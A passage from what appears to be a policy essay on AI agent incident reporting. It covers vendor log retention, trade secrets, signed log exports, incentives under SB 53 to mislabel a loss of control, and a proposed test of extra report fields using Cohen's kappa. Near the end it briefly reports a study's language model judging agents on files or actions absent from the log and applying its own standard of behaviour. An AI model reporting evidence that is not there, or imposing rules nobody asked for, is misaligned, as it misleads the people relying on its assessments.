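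Companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI normally stored nothing. A user who discovers the damage after two months could therefore find no log. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents handle things like purchases or financial decisions.

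Trade secrets justify withholding some fields more than others. A company may have good reason to protect its system prompt or training methods, but it has little reason to protect the mode displayed on a customer's screen. SB 53 requires the state to strongly consider trade secrets before passing reports to other parts of government, and to omit trade secrets from its yearly summaries. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes in which investigators can examine a system without publishing its details.

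The vendor may hold the only complete log even when nothing in it is secret. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation ID to a complaint, which helps its staff find the log but doesn't give the user a copy. For ordinary chatbots, a public share link partly solves this problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these links more reliable than screenshots because users can't doctor them, and they usually include more of the conversation. But screenshots can capture agents working outside a chat, where many of the disputed file edits happen. A log export signed digitally by the vendor would combine these advantages, though the signature would prove only that nobody had altered the record since the vendor signed it.

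A large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in California faces a penalty of up to a million dollars, so it has a reason to label an event an operator's mistake rather than a loss of control. A user who wants a refund has the opposite incentive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that governments should be able to verify what companies say about risks. For incident reports, that would mean letting the user and the vendor each enter a judgement about the cause, with their names and evidence, and having someone independent check a sample against the logs.

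### Testing whether the extra fields help

More fields make a form slower to complete, so researchers should test whether the added ones are worth including. They could take incidents with good logs and early interviews and write two reports of each, one with an ordinary description and one with the added fields. A different pair of coders would read each version and answer the two causal questions from the model report, so that nobody saw both versions of an incident.

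The comparison should cover more than how often coders agree, which was only 65% for causes in Tang and colleagues' study. Suppose that with the short reports, each coder answers "cannot determine" 80% of the time and "yes" and "no" 10% each. Two coders who answered at random in these proportions would agree in

0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 66% of cases.

If the added fields let coders answer "yes" and "no" 40% of the time each, chance agreement falls to 36%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *pₒ* for the observed agreement and *pₑ* for the agreement expected by chance,

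*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*.

Even if coders agree on 70% of incidents with both versions, kappa rises from 0.12 to 0.53. Tang and colleagues avoided kappa because it can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, so it would be best to publish kappa, the raw percentage of agreement, and the share of "cannot determine" answers.

A small test wouldn't be enough. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, a rise in agreement from 65% to 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 100 incidents and about 22 points with 30. With only 30 incidents, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

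Coders can also agree on the wrong answer. If a report vividly describes what the user expected, all of them might conclude that the user was confused, whatever the agent did. The researchers should therefore include staged incidents whose causes they already know, some of which contain a false account of what the user believed. Tang and colleagues found a related problem when they checked their language model's first pass. Some of its judgments against the agent relied on files or actions that weren't in the log. Others applied the model's own standard of good behaviour, although the developer hadn't complained.

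The log fields and the belief fields are also worth testing separately. If recording the mode and when it changed produces nearly all the improvement, software could fill in those fields automatically and most users wouldn't need an interview. If coders still can't agree without the user's account, reporting services will also need follow-up calls, which cost far more.
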